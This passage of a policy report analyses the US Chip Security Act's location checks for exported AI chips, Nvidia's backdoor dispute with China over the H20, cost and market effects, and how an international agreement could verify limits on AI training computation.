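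Firmware updates are a bigger backdoor risk than the location check itself. Nvidia already writes and signs the firmware that its GPUs run. If someone stole Nvidia's signing key, or a government ordered Nvidia to use it, a new version of the firmware could in principle do almost anything the hardware allows, including stopping the chip. This risk exists without the Chip Security Act, but the Act could increase it if owners had to install updates quickly to comply. They would have less time to test each update, and a malicious one would reach more machines before anyone noticed.

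The chips' own keys may not be safe either. Someone who extracted a key in a laboratory could build a machine that passed for the real GPU. That machine could answer location checks from the wrong country, and it could pass the test that cloud customers use before they trust a rented machine with private data. Smugglers have had little reason so far to pay for such work, but a location rule would give them one. A separate key for location checks would limit the damage to other customers, as long as the method for extracting one key didn't also expose the other. CSIS complains that the draft bill it examined doesn't specify how to verify a location if an attacker has compromised the protected part of the processor that stores this kind of secret.

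The biggest new target may be a record, stored outside the chips, of where each covered chip is and who uses it. Huizenga's amendment keeps this record optional, as in the original bill. It would also let Commerce demand the information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing an exported chip, not only from license holders. Companies would presumably have to declare an address, which is more precise than a timing check that may be accurate only to 50 miles. A foreign intelligence service that copied the record would learn where America's allies keep their AI computing power and who uses it. BIS, which has a small budget and outdated technology, would be responsible for guarding it.

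The same amendment partly addresses the Center's concern about domestic machines, since it doesn't direct Commerce to apply the requirements to chips in the United States or to products that aren't meant for AI data centers. It therefore wouldn't cover most of the CT scanners and game consoles mentioned in Nvidia's post. Nvidia could leave the check off domestic machines if it were an add-on program, but they might have it anyway if it were part of the standard firmware.

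The Action Fund's claim that companies would tell the government only about credible evidence of diversion also looks out of date. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic who wants a stricter bill, quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. That text would require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time for repairs. A chip that did not respond for long enough would therefore have to be reported, even if nobody suspected its owner. Huizenga's amendment made this reporting optional for Commerce. Neither text would give BIS a live feed, but BIS could learn a good deal about companies that had done nothing wrong.

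### Could a location rule grow into a kill switch?

The Center fears that it could, and cites two reports from January 2024 as evidence of interest in Washington. One, from the research organization RAND, proposed chips that could do only a limited amount of processing before their owner had to renew a license. It also proposed limiting which other chips each one could communicate with, which would make it harder to assemble a large cluster. The other, from CNAS, proposed similar controls and would also have required users to report data on their processing to the manufacturer. Both proposals go well beyond location checks, because RAND's system could stop a chip and CNAS's reporting requirement is a form of monitoring.

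The original bill called for a study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips, which gave some support to the Center's fear, but later versions moved away from this. Rehman found that under the committee's text, Commerce "may", rather than "shall", require further mechanisms it considers appropriate. Huizenga's amendment keeps "may" and drops both modified chips and workload verification from the study topics. It also directs Commerce to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks.

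But the amendment could still lead to kill switches. Commerce would still study "any other method" it thinks suitable for preventing unauthorized use, which would include a start-up license. Like the July 2025 draft, the amendment neither directs Commerce to require kill switches nor forbids them. It also leaves Commerce's other export-control powers unchanged. A future administration that wanted kill switches could argue that it had the authority to require them, and the chipmakers would probably sue. Shao (2026), in a note for a New York University law journal, criticizes the bill's ambiguous language more generally and warns that the bill could harm the US chip industry without improving security.

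Going from locating chips to disabling them is a smaller technical step than supporters suggest, though still a real one. A start-up license would need a key in each chip, a list of chips and their owners, and servers that the chips contact regularly, all of which a full location system would already have. Chipmakers would still have to design firmware or hardware that stops a chip from running without permission, and owners of existing chips would have good reason not to install it. New chips would be easier because the function could be built in.

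Foster already plans to propose such a license in the next Congress. According to Infobae, the present bill would let officials locate a diverted chip but not turn it off, and Foster wants to change that limitation, which reassures the industry. So the fear of a kill switch has some basis. It is a reason to ban disabling functions outright by law, so that anyone who wanted them later would have to persuade Congress to lift the ban. It is a weaker reason to reject location checks, because Congress or a determined administration could pursue kill switches without them.

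### The H20 summons

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, its chip for the Chinese market. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the announcement. The CAC said that Nvidia's chips had serious security problems and that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions. It added that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It ordered Nvidia to explain the H20's "vulnerabilities and backdoors" and submit supporting documents, citing Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

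The CAC published no evidence that the H20 contained either function. It named no experts, described no flaw and released no test results. Chinese specialists who praised the summons the next day spoke conditionally. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, began his comment with "If Nvidia's chips really have backdoor risks", according to CTILS's *Experts* (2025).

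The accusation about location tracking is more plausible than the one about remote shutdown. The H20 belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100, on which engineers had just built a working location check, so similar software could probably locate an H20 too if its owner installed it. That doesn't mean that anyone was tracking H20s in China, where Nvidia was selling them legally. The CAC's only support for the shutdown accusation was its claim that the technology was mature. Engineers can build a kill switch, but that isn't evidence that Nvidia had put one in the H20.

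Nvidia denied the charge the same day. According to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, a spokesperson told the Associated Press that Nvidia's chips have no backdoors that "would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". The following week, Nvidia published its post against backdoors in both English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The post therefore addressed worried customers in China as well as lawmakers in Washington, which may explain why it denies so much more than the Chip Security Act proposed. It contains no technical evidence, and a company's word won't satisfy a government that already distrusts it. Proving that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has no hidden function is extremely difficult.

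The timing suggests that the CAC's concerns were not only technical. The Trump administration had lifted its block on H20 sales about two weeks before the CAC summoned Nvidia. On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors and advised people in sensitive posts to use Chinese ones. Two days later, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring location verification. According to Geopolitechs, the CAC acted mainly because of the American plans for location checks. *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also mentions these plans.

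A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and the provisions that Geopolitechs cites cap fines for a company at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a tiny sum for Nvidia. A formal cybersecurity review was the larger threat. In 2023 the CAC opened one into Micron, an American maker of memory chips, and announced within two months that Micron's products had failed. Operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying them, and other Chinese companies became wary of them. The CAC had not opened such a review of Nvidia when Geopolitechs wrote, shortly after the summons.

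By August 2026, Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centers was near zero, according to The Standard. The summons can't be the only cause, because Washington's conditions on sales and Beijing's reluctance to buy had both held back shipments.

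## What would it cost, and would buyers go elsewhere?

Chip companies and their trade groups also object to the Chip Security Act on practical grounds, saying that location checks may not be feasible, would be expensive, and would lead foreign customers to buy from someone else. There is good evidence that chipmakers can locate their chips and that the equipment would be cheap. There is much less evidence about lost sales, which could cost the industry far more than the checks.

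### Is the mandate feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) objects that the bill's requirements are "untested" and may be infeasible. Technology and chip trade associations raised similar objections in a July 2025 letter. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, they wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" first and said it needed years of further review.

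Bill Foster, however, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do what the bill required. That goes further than anything Nvidia has said in public, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster is the only source for this account, and he is trying to pass the bill.

Nvidia apparently told other people in Congress the opposite. Former congressional staffers told Semafor that in 2025 the company said it couldn't build a way to locate its chips, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). Nvidia said this would take entirely new technology and that smugglers could easily fool it. One former staffer said their committee spent six months countering what Nvidia had told other offices.

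Both accounts could be accurate. The engineers who spoke to Foster, a physicist, may have been discussing whether a chip can be located at all, while the lobbyists may have been discussing a system that could withstand smugglers. But the claim that location checks would need entirely new technology was wrong by July 2025 at the latest, because a small team had by then located an H100 using public software. Nvidia has since built its own version and told foreign neoclouds to use it, which is better evidence than anyone's memory of a conversation.

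The SIA's objection is not fully independent of Nvidia's. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, is a longtime SIA board member and helped direct its lobbying, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. A former SIA official told CBS that people grew frustrated with the group because "they would just be echoing what Nvidia was saying". This is one unnamed person's view of an association with about 20 large members, and the SIA's objection could be correct even if it is self-interested.

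The method has not been tested at full scale. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists as open questions whether the checks can handle millions of chips and how to keep false alarms from disrupting honest users.

The number of messages shouldn't be a problem. If a million chips each answered 20 challenges a day from each of five landmark servers, they would send 100 million replies a day, or about 1,200 a second. Divided among 40 servers, that is roughly 30 a second each, which an ordinary computer can easily handle.

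False alarms are harder to predict. Suppose that each day one in 1,000 correctly located chips replies too slowly for the server to confirm its location. A million chips would then produce 1,000 false alarms a day. If the delays were unrelated, flagging only chips that failed three days in a row would remove nearly all of these false alarms. But chips in the same building share a network connection, so a fault that delays one chip may delay thousands, and it may last a week. Measuring the real rate would require running the checks at many sites, which supports the trade associations' point about testing.

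The Action Fund calls the companies' demand for proof a Catch-22, because the companies also oppose the deployment that would supply it. A limited trial would be one way to resolve this. The 2024 IAPS report suggested that chip designers begin with chips at particularly high risk of diversion. Commerce could similarly require checks in a few countries first and measure the false alarms. Bill Huizenga's amendment to the defense bill would allow this by letting Commerce set different requirements by region.

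The May 2025 bill set a deadline of 180 days, shorter than Avellar and Grunewald's estimate of about a year for delay-based checks and much shorter than the two to four years in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A company could reasonably have called it infeasible to get a worldwide ping system running in six months, but the bill required only techniques that were already "feasible and appropriate", and later versions accept inspections or existing security practices. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates software timing checks as a near-term option and says that hardware with strong tamper resistance still needs research. No version of the bill would require such hardware from the start.

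### What would the servers cost?

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a delay-based system would cost less than $1 million for firmware development and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. They cite the 2024 IAPS report for both figures, but that report's summary gives a much lower cost of less than $1 million to set up the system and maintain it for several years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeats the lower figure and also cites IAPS, so the three publications don't provide three independent estimates.

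In a note, IAPS calls its server cost estimates "extremely tentative back-of-the-napkin calculations". Each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, and several dozen servers at most would be enough. At those rates, forty servers would cost $300,000 to $900,000 over three years, which fits the summary.

The higher estimate probably assumes more servers. IAPS has also given a figure of 100 to 500 servers, which at $25,000 per server per year would cost exactly $2.5 million to $12.5 million. This is only a guess at how Avellar and Grunewald got the range, because they don't show their calculation. A cost of $25,000 would be about four times the highest running cost in the IAPS note, but it might include staff and security.

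| Basis of the estimate | Landmark servers | Cost over three years |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS's server prices | 40 | $300,000 to $900,000 |
| IAPS's server prices | 500 | $3.75 million to $11.25 million |
| Avellar and Grunewald's yearly range | Not stated | $7.5 million to $37.5 million |

All of these amounts are small compared with the price of the chips. Freedom Bunker, citing Bloomberg, reports that Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 processors in November 2025, worth about $787 million. That is about $45,000 per chip. The highest estimate for the landmark network is $12.5 million a year, the price of fewer than 280 chips.

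If the system covered a million exported chips, $12.5 million a year would be $12.50 per chip. Even if the real cost were ten times higher, it would be $125 per chip per year, or about 0.3 percent of the price of a GB300, so the disagreement between the estimates matters little to whether chipmakers can afford the servers.

### Costs outside the estimates

The estimates cover firmware and servers but leave out most of the labor. Data center owners would have to install the software and change their firewall settings so that the chips could exchange messages with the landmarks. That may take only a few hours per site, but any downtime would be expensive. A $45,000 chip that lasts five years loses about $25 in value a day. If an update took a million chips offline for a day, their owners would lose about $25 million, twice the highest estimate for a year of landmark servers. Owners could avoid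 most of this loss by installing the update during routine maintenance, so Commerce has good reason not to rush the deadline.

Someone would also have to follow up when chips stopped replying. If there were 1,000 cases a month and each took half a day, the work would require about 25 full-time staff. Exporters could do some of it, but BIS would still have to examine the serious cases, and its staff are already stretched.

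Sites that stay offline would need inspections, which Avellar and Grunewald describe as effective but labor-intensive and costly. If each visit cost $20,000, 500 visits a year would cost $10 million, nearly as much as the largest landmark network. Each visit would cost $2 per chip at a data center with 10,000 GPUs, but $400 per chip at a company with 50.

To handle random return requests, embassies and commercial offices would need secure storage and staff who could recognize a fake chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting the program at first to a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. If BIS kept 100 spare chips to lend to owners, they would cost $4.5 million at the GB300 price.

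The cost of complying would depend a lot on the method. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded that pings were the cheapest option, according to MIT Technology Review's account in Infobae. A company that chose inspections to avoid an outside connection might pay more.

Congress could ask for better figures. An amendment Huizenga drafted in June 2026, in the House Rules Committee's files, calls for an assessment of what chip security mechanisms would cost and which would be feasible and cost-effective. The assessment would be most useful if it counted the work of customers and investigators as well as the price of the technology.

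### Would foreign buyers leave?

Losing even a few customers could cost chipmakers more than the checks. Suppose American companies exported a million AI chips a year at $45,000 each, for total sales of $45 billion. If 1 percent of those sales went to foreign competitors, the companies would lose $450 million in revenue, 36 times the highest estimate of the landmark servers' yearly cost.

Industry executives expect the chip measures in the defense bill to discourage export deals, particularly if tracking becomes mandatory, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Trade groups say Chinese companies would take some of the market. The article also says the push in Congress could cost Nvidia and other companies billions of dollars. But that figure covers three bills together, including one that could restrict sales to China directly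 and another about chipmaking equipment, so it isn't an estimate for location checks alone.

Some buyers may object less to location checks than to revealing who rents their chips. In January 2026, US officials were drafting license conditions for Nvidia's H200 exports to China. They wanted sellers to know who their cloud customers were before shipping. Teter called that requirement a deal-killer, according to a Semafor report relayed by Freedom Bunker. Chinese customers had unusual reasons to resist American questions, so buyers elsewhere might react differently. Still, the episode suggests the November 2026 rule on remote access, which makes exporters consider who will use a data center, could put off more customers than a check that places a chip within 100 km.

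The Chip Security Act would apply to all American chipmakers, so a customer couldn't avoid it by switching from Nvidia to AMD. Foreign neoclouds could avoid Nvidia's own requirement that way. If they started to do so, Nvidia might have reason to prefer a law.

### The satellite precedent

Opponents of the bill point to what happened to American satellite makers. In 1998 Congress responded to reports that American companies may have helped China improve its rockets. It used that year's defense bill to put commercial communications satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the export rules for missiles and fighter jets.

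Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman who voted for the change, now thinks it backfired. He writes in Townhall that foreign manufacturers developed satellites without American components and marketed them as "ITAR-free". Congress took nearly 15 years to reform the rules. By then the Defense and State Departments had concluded that the restrictions were harming both the industry and national security.

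That conclusion is the most persuasive part of the story because neither department stood to profit from satellite sales. The precedent shows that a rule meant to protect American technology can encourage foreign companies to do without it. Tiahrt gives no sales figures, so we can't tell from his article how many customers left because of the rules and how many found a better or cheaper satellite.

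Foreign satellite makers could escape US rules by replacing American components, but leaving American AI chips would be harder. A data center would have to replace the whole chip and adapt the software written for it. Tiahrt argues that customers are hard to win back once they have invested in a competing system. For now, that helps Nvidia, whose customers have already invested in its chips and software. A rival chipmaker might also remain subject to US controls, because the United States can extend its rules to foreign products made with American technology.

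The rules would also change less than they did for satellites, which moved into a much stricter export system. Advanced AI chips already need licenses for many countries. For a buyer in Malaysia who now needs a license, the Chip Security Act would mainly add a check after delivery.

Tiahrt's warning about writing rules into law is more relevant to AI chips. The administration couldn't loosen the satellite restrictions without another act of Congress, so foreign companies had years to build businesses around them. The May 2025 bill has no waiver and could create the same problem. The House committee's version would let Commerce waive some requirements if they threatened American competitiveness. That would make mistakes easier to correct, but it would also give companies a reason to keep lobbying for waivers.

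### What Huawei's sales show

Tiahrt also cites the growth of Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips. He says it shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. He doesn't give a source for these figures, so they are weak evidence until Huawei or a market research firm confirms them.

Even if the figures are right, they don't show that location checks drive buyers away. The shipments were in China, where US rules ban Nvidia's best chips and Nvidia's data-center revenue had fallen to almost nothing by August. Huawei's growth is better evidence that export bans help Chinese chipmakers by removing their competition. A better test of location checks would be how many chips Huawei sells in countries where customers can choose between Huawei and Nvidia.

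A count of chips also doesn't measure how much computing power Huawei supplied. For example, 572,000 chips that were each a third as fast as an H100 would match about 191,000 H100s.

The concern about Huawei is more reasonable over the longer term. Sales in China can pay for the development of better chips, which Huawei could later offer abroad without an American location check. Some governments might prefer those chips, just as Beijing says it doesn't trust the H20. But they would need a supplier with enough chips to sell and software their engineers could use.

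Nvidia's tracking requirement for foreign neoclouds could eventually show whether tracking drives customers to other suppliers. But the requirement dates only from 30 November, and Nvidia has stopped shipping to much of Southeast Asia because of the new BIS rule. A fall in sales there would therefore be weak evidence that customers object to tracking.

### Could trackable chips be sold more widely?

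Supporters of location checks argue that the checks could help American exports, because BIS would have less reason to restrict sales to whole countries if it could tell which chips had stayed where they were allowed to be. IAPS made this argument in 2024, and Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress turned it into a detailed proposal in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*.

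Burga wanted to change an exception in the AI Diffusion Rule that would have let a company in a partly restricted country import 1,700 H100-class chips a year without a license. In countries with a high risk of smuggling, he wanted to cut the limit to 200, but keep it at 1,700 for chips with approved security features, such as a location check. At his price of about $25,000 per chip, a company there could have bought $42.5 million of secure chips a year without a license, but only $5 million of ordinary ones.

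This would have given Nvidia a strong reason to make its chips trackable. But no customer could have bought more chips than before, because the proposal tightened the rules for ordinary chips without loosening them for secure ones. Burga notes that the government could instead loosen the rules for secure chips, and only that approach would increase sales compared with sales under the existing limits.

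He gives an example from 2016, when BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies protected it with strong encryption. The major American cloud companies now offer services that meet the standard and advertise that they do. The comparison with location checks is imperfect, because customers want encryption for their own protection. A location check mostly benefits the US government, so customers would need something in return, such as quicker access to chips.

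Burga also warns that blanket requirements could backfire if they forced companies to use security features that weren't ready. But he thinks the government could reasonably require delay-based checks. He would not use any of these features to justify selling more advanced chips to China or Russia, because their governments might be able to defeat the features.

The November 2026 rule rescinded the exception that Burga wanted to change, but it made his general argument more relevant. If buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand had to choose between trackable Nvidia chips and no Nvidia chips, many would probably accept the tracking. BIS could encourage them by approving licenses faster or allowing larger orders for customers whose earlier chips had passed their location checks. The Chip Security Act doesn't require BIS to do either, so a neocloud could install the checks and still wait just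 as long for its next license.

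## What would an international AI agreement need to check?

No international agreement limits how much computation a developer may use to train an AI model. Researchers have still worked out in some detail how states could verify such a limit, because a government that accepts one will want evidence that its rivals are complying. The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* is one sign of demand for ways to verify compliance. Location checks could supply part of the evidence, but inspectors would also have to establish what the chips computed and whether anyone was hiding any.

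### What states might agree to

A treaty could limit the size of data centers. It could also cap the computation used in any one training run or require a license for each run. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods for detecting violations of such rules. It also mentions a more drastic plan, in which states would hand the most advanced work to a joint international project and outlaw it everywhere else.

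A pause would forbid developers from training a model further or deploying it widely while the model posed unmanageable security risks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes a pause among the rules that its methods could eventually check. A developer who broke the pause would have a more capable model and a suspicious training history. States could also slow development without stopping it, such as by raising a cap on a fixed schedule.

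Other rules would cover deployment and might require safety tests before a model goes into wide use, or filters that block dangerous requests. Inspectors couldn't check these by looking only at training, because a developer could train a model legally and switch the filters off later. Testing the public version of the model wouldn't be enough either. Baker and colleagues note that a dishonest developer might recognize the inspectors' questions and give them special answers, or run another model in secret.

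*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates several possible agreements by whether states could verify them. The last column assumes five years of serious effort.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | The same |
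| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Caps, pauses and deployment rules all regulate computations in data centers. A state can count the chips in a shipment, but it can't reliably tell what a rival's chips are computing.

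### From a cap to a list of facts

A cap on training computation is the easiest of these rules to put into numbers. Suppose a treaty banned any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, about ten times the size of the largest runs that Wasil and colleagues cited for 2024. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and might reach 40 percent of that in practice. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so a run at the cap would need

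10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach the cap in 29 days, and 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days. To show that nobody had exceeded it, inspectors would have to answer five questions:

1. How many AI chips exist?
2. Where are they?
3. Which of them can work together?
4. What did they compute?
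5. Does anyone have chips or data centers that they haven't declared?

It makes sense to start counting AI chips at the factories, because few factories can make advanced chips and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, needed for the most advanced ones. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area and its number of lithography machines. But a count that started with next year's output would miss the millions of AI chips that have already left the factories.

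Once inspectors know how many chips exist, they can use location checks to find out whether any are missing. If factories had made 5 million chips and inspectors could locate 4.9 million of them, the remaining 100,000 would be enough to break the cap in about a month. Some might be broken or in storage, but inspectors would need to confirm that.

The third question arises because the cap applies to a whole training run, which can be split among several sites. A site with 5,000 H100s would need about 19 months to reach the cap, so a treaty might exempt sites of that size. But 20 such sites could reach it together in 29 days if their chips exchanged data fast enough. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a state that wanted to break a cap would probably try to spread the run out, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centers. To be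 safe, Harack and colleagues assume that splitting a run among many sites reduces its efficiency by almost nothing.

Knowing where every chip is would still not settle the fourth question, because the same chips can run an existing model for users one week and train a new one the next without being moved.

Baker and colleagues arrange the problem differently, adapting a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Owners would declare their large clusters and how they used them, and inspectors would check that

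- the declared jobs really happened as described;
- those jobs obeyed the rules;
- the declared clusters did no other large jobs; and
- nobody has an undeclared cluster big enough to matter.

If all four claims are true, nobody can have broken the rules on a large scale, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. But a cheat has to defeat only one check, and would choose the weakest. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of spotting a false declaration and a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden cluster, a cheat would hide a cluster. A cheat could also combine small violations, such as some unreported hours at a declared site and a few thousand hidden chips. To guard against this, each check could use a lower threshold than the treaty does, perhaps half as high.

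Even a well-verified cap would become less effective as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halved the computation needed to train a model, a developer could legally build one that had previously required twice the cap. Baker and colleagues think that no fixed limit can hold back a capability indefinitely. Verification could still let governments understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before they spread. The cap also covers only part of what makes a model powerful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concentrates on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, but says that states may later need rules for the stages that follow.

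### How much depends on location?

The four main reports give chip location different roles. It matters most in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, where checking a cap begins with finding the chips. Inspectors would then rule out sites too small to matter and confirm that the others had not carried out a large run. They could start locating chips immediately by counting them in person and installing cameras to check that none left. Remote checks would need better protection for the chips' secret keys.

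Baker and colleagues use location mainly to rule out hidden clusters. Inspectors would follow random samples of chips from factory to destruction, confirming each chip's location and owner. People with only a few chips could be exempt. This method is less technically demanding than most others in the report. Chips already in use would be a problem, though, because inspectors would have to reconstruct their histories.

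In their 2024 survey, Wasil and colleagues list automatic location tracking as one of ten verification methods. They group it with methods that require states to agree on how manufacturers build chips, and they warn that owners might alter the hardware or fake its location. Harack and colleagues treat location as optional information in a chip registry. Because the exact position of a military chip could be sensitive, they suggest recording an approximate one. Alternatively, a state could publicly take responsibility for a chip and prove on request that it still has the chip.

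| Report | Role of chip location | Readiness of workload verification |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | One of ten methods | Reporting by the chips themselves is a long-term goal |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Starting point for checking a cap | Most methods need years of research; inspections can replace some |
| Baker and colleagues | Evidence that nobody has a hidden cluster | Cheats could probably defeat the technical methods until research advances |
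| Harack and colleagues | Optional entry in a chip registry | Not ready today; possible within a few years of serious work |

None of the reports treats location as sufficient. This consensus is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reports share some authors. Miles Brundage worked on both the Baker and Harack reports, and Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the *Mechanisms* report, also contributed to Harack's. But the conclusion holds regardless, since someone can use a chip to break a training cap without moving it.

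### What did the chips compute?

Workload verification can begin with what researchers call compute accounting. The owner declares each large job and the number of chip-days it took. Inspectors check those declarations, subtract the verified chip-days from the total available, and see whether enough remain for a forbidden run.

The more chips a country has, the more precise its accounts must be. A country with 100,000 H100s has 36.5 million chip-days a year, and a run at the 10²⁶ cap would use about 8 percent of them. With a million H100s, the same run would use only 0.8 percent, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent of the year's chip-days, including those when chips were idle or awaiting repair. Monthly accounts would make a fast run easier to notice, but a cheat could spread the run over a year using about 8,000 chips.

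This is a serious problem for methods that observe chips from the outside. Power meters could show that a declared job was running more slowly than it should, or that the chips were using more electricity than the job needed. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that these measurements are imprecise and work best when a treaty can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. If the measurements had a 1 percent error, a country with a million chips could run a forbidden job without being detected.

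Inspectors could also test a declared training run by repeating parts of it. They would rerun a few randomly chosen segments on chips they trusted and check whether the results roughly matched the developer's records. This would take much less computation than repeating the whole run. However, a developer might be able to fabricate records of a run that never happened, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes among the unsolved research problems.

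Repeating a segment would also expose the developer's model and code, which are among its most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that the states would build and guard together. It would work as follows:

1. While a job runs, equipment at the developer's site calculates a short string, called a cryptographic commitment, from the model, code and data. The string doesn't reveal them.
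2. The developer gives the string to the inspectors.
3. Later, the developer brings the model, code and data to the neutral data center in encrypted form. If it has changed anything, the string no longer matches.
4. Computers there run the inspectors' tests and release only the results.

Existing chips with confidential computing could produce the commitments, or states could install new hardware in the data center's network. Harack and colleagues estimate that this separate hardware might take as little as several months to design and deploy. New features inside the AI chips would take years, because manufacturers would have to produce enough new chips to make up a meaningful share of those in use.

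The chips can provide the clearest evidence of what they are computing, but they may not be secure enough. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and related security functions. Software updates can fix some flaws, but others are permanent, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

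A cruder approach would make large training runs impractical instead of trying to recognize them. Owners would arrange their chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger flow of data between chips in the same training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* presents this approach as especially promising because it needs only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would have to examine and monitor the hardware, but wouldn't need to see any code.

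Some evidence could come from people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a secret project of that size would involve many people who might talk. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programs and interviews could each cover every part of the problem, with little preparation. But Harack and colleagues argue that a state could keep witnesses away from inspectors or give secret work only to people it trusted, so an agreement shouldn't rest mainly on this evidence. Their caution seems right when the suspected violator is a government that controls its own police. These methods may also become less effective as AI does more of the work of building AI, since fewer people would know about a violation.

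How soon verification could be ready depends partly on how much access states would grant inspectors. The *Mechanisms* report says that verification is probably feasible even if states need it very soon, because inspectors with enough access can often make up for missing technology. This is compatible with Harack and colleagues' view that states can't verify such rules today, since no state has granted inspectors this access and nobody has built the neutral data center.

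Research funding has been small. Baker and colleagues found that funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for a leading proposal to attach secure monitoring devices to AI chips, less than the price of 100 GB300 processors. The five years given by Harack and colleagues should therefore be counted from the start of a serious government effort, not from their 2025 report.

### Finding what nobody declared

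Inspectors can check what a state declares and still miss a large secret program, as they did in Iraq. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found no sign that Iraq had diverted it. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been running a secret program to enrich uranium. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had not visited.

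The earlier inspections had mainly checked whether the material Iraq declared was still there. They gave little evidence about anything Iraq had left out. In 1997, the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places in countries that accept it.

An AI treaty could fail in the same way. Inspectors might find every declared chip in its rack and confirm every declared job, while a forbidden run used 10,000 other H100s for 290 days in a building the inspectors didn't know about. Those chips would draw about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. A large factory could use that much power, and it is roughly a tenth of the capacity of the Malaysian data center that Megaspeed lost in April.

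Satellite images can show cooling equipment and waste heat, and electricity grid records may show unexplained demand. These methods work best for very large data centers. Wasil and colleagues note that a state could put a data center underground, release its heat into a large body of water, or place it inside a power plant, where heavy electrical equipment would attract little attention. Satellite images also can't show what the computers in a building are doing.

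Judging by Tuwaitha, a country could also hide rooms at declared sites. The IAEA checks the design of nuclear facilities, partly by visiting during construction, so that nobody can add secret rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centers, and also using suppliers' records, because a data center needs many specialized parts besides its chips. Satellites might miss an underwater site, but few companies know how to build one, and their employees could report it.

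Tracking chips may be easier than finding the buildings that hide them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends putting more effort into tracking chips because only a few companies can make them, while almost any large building could house them. Tracking chips also helps when a state divides a training run among many small sites, none of which would look unusual from above. But this depends on counting every chip at the factory, including those from any factory the treaty's members control, and the count would miss chips made in a secret factory. Wasil and colleagues suggest searching for secret factories from the air or from space, by their appearance and heat.

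Verifying an agreement would probably require help from national intelligence agencies. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from these agencies rather than from its own inspections. Their evidence can be hard to use, because revealing it may also reveal how they got it. Smaller states would have to rely on the intelligence that larger ones chose to share.

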